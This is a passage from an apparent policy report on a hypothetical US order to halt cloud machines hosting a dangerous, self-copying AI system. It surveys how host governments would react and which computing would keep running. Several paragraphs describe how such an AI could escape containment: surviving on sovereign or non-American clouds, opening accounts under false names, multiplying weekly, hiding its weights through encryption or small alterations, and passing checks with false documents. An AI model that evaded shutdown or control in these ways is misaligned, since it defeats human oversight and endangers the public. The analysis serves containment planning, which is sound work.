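The following assessments are forecasts, since no host state has faced such an order. They all start from the technical limit that no host state except China could quickly restart the machines without the parent's software, unless the cloud runs separately from its American supplier.

Most governments also wouldn't want to restart everything if they believed Washington. They would want to exempt their hospitals and banks and to make the decision themselves. A friendly government would most likely issue its own order to stop the machines, which would also protect local staff from liability for helping.

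If foreign governments didn't believe Washington, its recent record would make them hard to persuade. Commerce never published its evidence against Fable 5. The gap in IEEPA could deepen their distrust. If foreign customers lost their machines while companies in Ohio went on using the same chips, many governments would suspect that the United States was using a security scare to help its own industry.

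The European Union has two main tools, but neither would get the halted machines running again. Its blocking statute doesn't currently list the general text of IEEPA, and adding it would take weeks at best. The Anti-Coercion Instrument allows retaliation against economic pressure, such as taxes on American technology companies or measures against American energy imports. According to CSIS, the Commission has to propose using it, and at least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65% of the EU's population, have to agree. The EU would probably spend the first week demanding evidence and exemptions, and would retaliate only if the halt lasted for weeks or seemed to favor American companies.

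**Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands.** In April 2022, Germany used its foreign trade law to put Gazprom's German subsidiary under the control of the energy regulator, so it has a recent model for taking over a foreign-owned company. It would probably threaten a similar takeover to get exemptions. France seems the most likely to resist openly. A 2023 law lets it requisition people, property and services when activities essential to the nation are threatened, and it has S3NS and Bleu to fall back on. Italy can veto certain corporate decisions in strategic companies, but that would do little to stop a command sent from Seattle. The Netherlands moved quickly against Nexperia under a 1952 law, but that law concerns goods, and a court might doubt that rented computing qualifies.

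**The United Kingdom.** British ministers could use the 1980 act to forbid companies in Britain to comply, as they did over the pipeline, but this wouldn't bind engineers in Seattle. They can also make emergency regulations that last up to 30 days and allow property to be requisitioned. Britain is more likely to cooperate than most countries, partly because its AI Security Institute has the expertise to check American claims. If the institute agreed that the system was dangerous, the government would probably order its own halt within a day or two.

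**Switzerland.** Swiss law bans unauthorized official acts for foreign states, which could deter staff in Zurich from helping, but the government could authorize their help. It can also issue its own emergency orders. It would probably insist on a formal request, then agree if the evidence was good.

**India.** A 2023 law lets the government take over telecommunications networks in an emergency, though it may not cover data centers. India would probably object in public, as it did over Nayara, even if it privately agreed that the danger was real. Its courts could order the providers' local subsidiaries to restore service. The prospect of such an order may have influenced Microsoft in the Nayara case, which involved only one customer. A court order would be less effective if obeying it meant defying a U.S. presidential order during an emergency.

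**The Gulf states.** State-linked companies such as G42 in the United Arab Emirates own or build many of the region's largest data centers, including ones that American companies use, so Gulf governments could take physical control of the machines more easily than most governments could. But they are unlikely to try, because they need American licenses for their next shipments of advanced chips. Saudi Arabia has both American and Chinese operators, so some customers there could switch to a Chinese one.

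**China.** The order from Washington probably wouldn't stop anything in the Amazon and Microsoft regions in China, because their Chinese operators would wait for instructions from Beijing. If the Chinese government believed the danger was real, it could order its own halt within hours.

### Step four: what would keep running

The order names three companies that together receive about two-thirds of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure. Other American firms rent out AI machines, and some, such as Meta, run large data centers mainly for themselves. The U.S. government could send orders to these firms too if it could identify them.

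The US government has less control over clouds built to work without an American parent. S3NS, Bleu and Delos could probably keep their machines running, and so could Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud if its German managers found a legal reason to refuse the order. A design that protects a ministry from political pressure would also protect any copy of the AI system that had got onto these clouds.

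Other providers have no American parent, including OVHcloud in France and Alibaba and Huawei in China. Richardson and colleagues also found data center projects worth more than $10 billion with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. Universities, companies and governments also have their own machines. An AI system that could open accounts under false names at Amazon could probably do the same elsewhere. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work will move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt the same rules.

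Even a small share of surviving copies matters if they can multiply. Suppose the order stops 90% of 5,000 copies, leaving 500, and that these double every week. There would be 5,000 again after a little over three weeks. Stopping 99% would delay this to between six and seven weeks. The weekly doubling is invented, but at any steady rate of growth, each further tenfold cut in the surviving copies adds the same delay. Growth might be slower while the largest providers were refusing requests for new AI machines, because the copies would be competing with every other displaced customer for the remaining machines.

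The model's weights would survive too. Anyone can keep them on an ordinary disk, and the halt would leave many copies in the stopped accounts. If Amazon turned the machines back on, the AI system would start again along with everyone else's programs. Amazon could search the stored files for the weights, but encryption would hide some copies, and small alterations could make others harder to recognize.

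The providers would therefore need a plan for restarting, and the verification role that Heim and colleagues describe would help. A provider could restore hospitals and other well-known customers first. It could then require each remaining customer to prove its identity and explain what its machines were doing. The provider could check that explanation against its own usage records. This might take weeks for tens of thousands of accounts. Some copies would get through with false documents, and host states would push harder each week for the remaining accounts to be restarted.

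### If the order came from Beijing

The Chinese government could give the same order to Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, and would face fewer legal obstacles at home. In July 2021, Chinese regulators ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi four days after the company listed its shares in New York. A Chinese provider would be very unlikely to ask a court to suspend such an order.

There is less evidence about what the headquarters of Chinese providers can stop abroad. In November 2023, a fault in Alibaba Cloud's system for checking access keys disrupted its services in every region for hours, so at least some of its controls are shared worldwide. Like Google's outage, though, this was an accident.

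The order would also cover less of the world's computing. In eight countries, all the investment that Richardson and colleagues could link to a known American or Chinese operator came from Chinese companies, compared with 26 countries where it all came from American companies. The Chinese companies' projects are mostly in African countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Senegal, and in South Asian countries such as Bangladesh. The Chinese share is probably larger than it appears in public data.

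Host states' reactions would depend on how much they relied on Chinese providers. Germany has many alternatives to Alibaba, so it could let the machines stop and help customers move. Zambia would have fewer alternatives and less technical capacity to restart the machines itself. Both countries might ask whether Beijing was really responding to a dangerous AI system, just as they would ask about Washington. Neither Beijing nor Washington could recall the open-weight models that its country's developers have already published.

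The two governments could do far more together. In the count of nine large providers, US and Chinese orders could reach the operators of 126 of the 132 cloud regions with AI chips, or 95%. No other pair of governments could reach nearly as many, though the count leaves out private machines and smaller clouds.

The Chinese government probably wouldn't stop its own companies' machines based only on American claims. It would want to see the evidence and perhaps a sample of the AI system, and American officials would worry about giving either to a government they accuse of copying American models. The two governments might reach an agreement in days if the system was already attacking Chinese hospitals too. Otherwise, the copies on Alibaba's machines could keep running while they argued over what to share.
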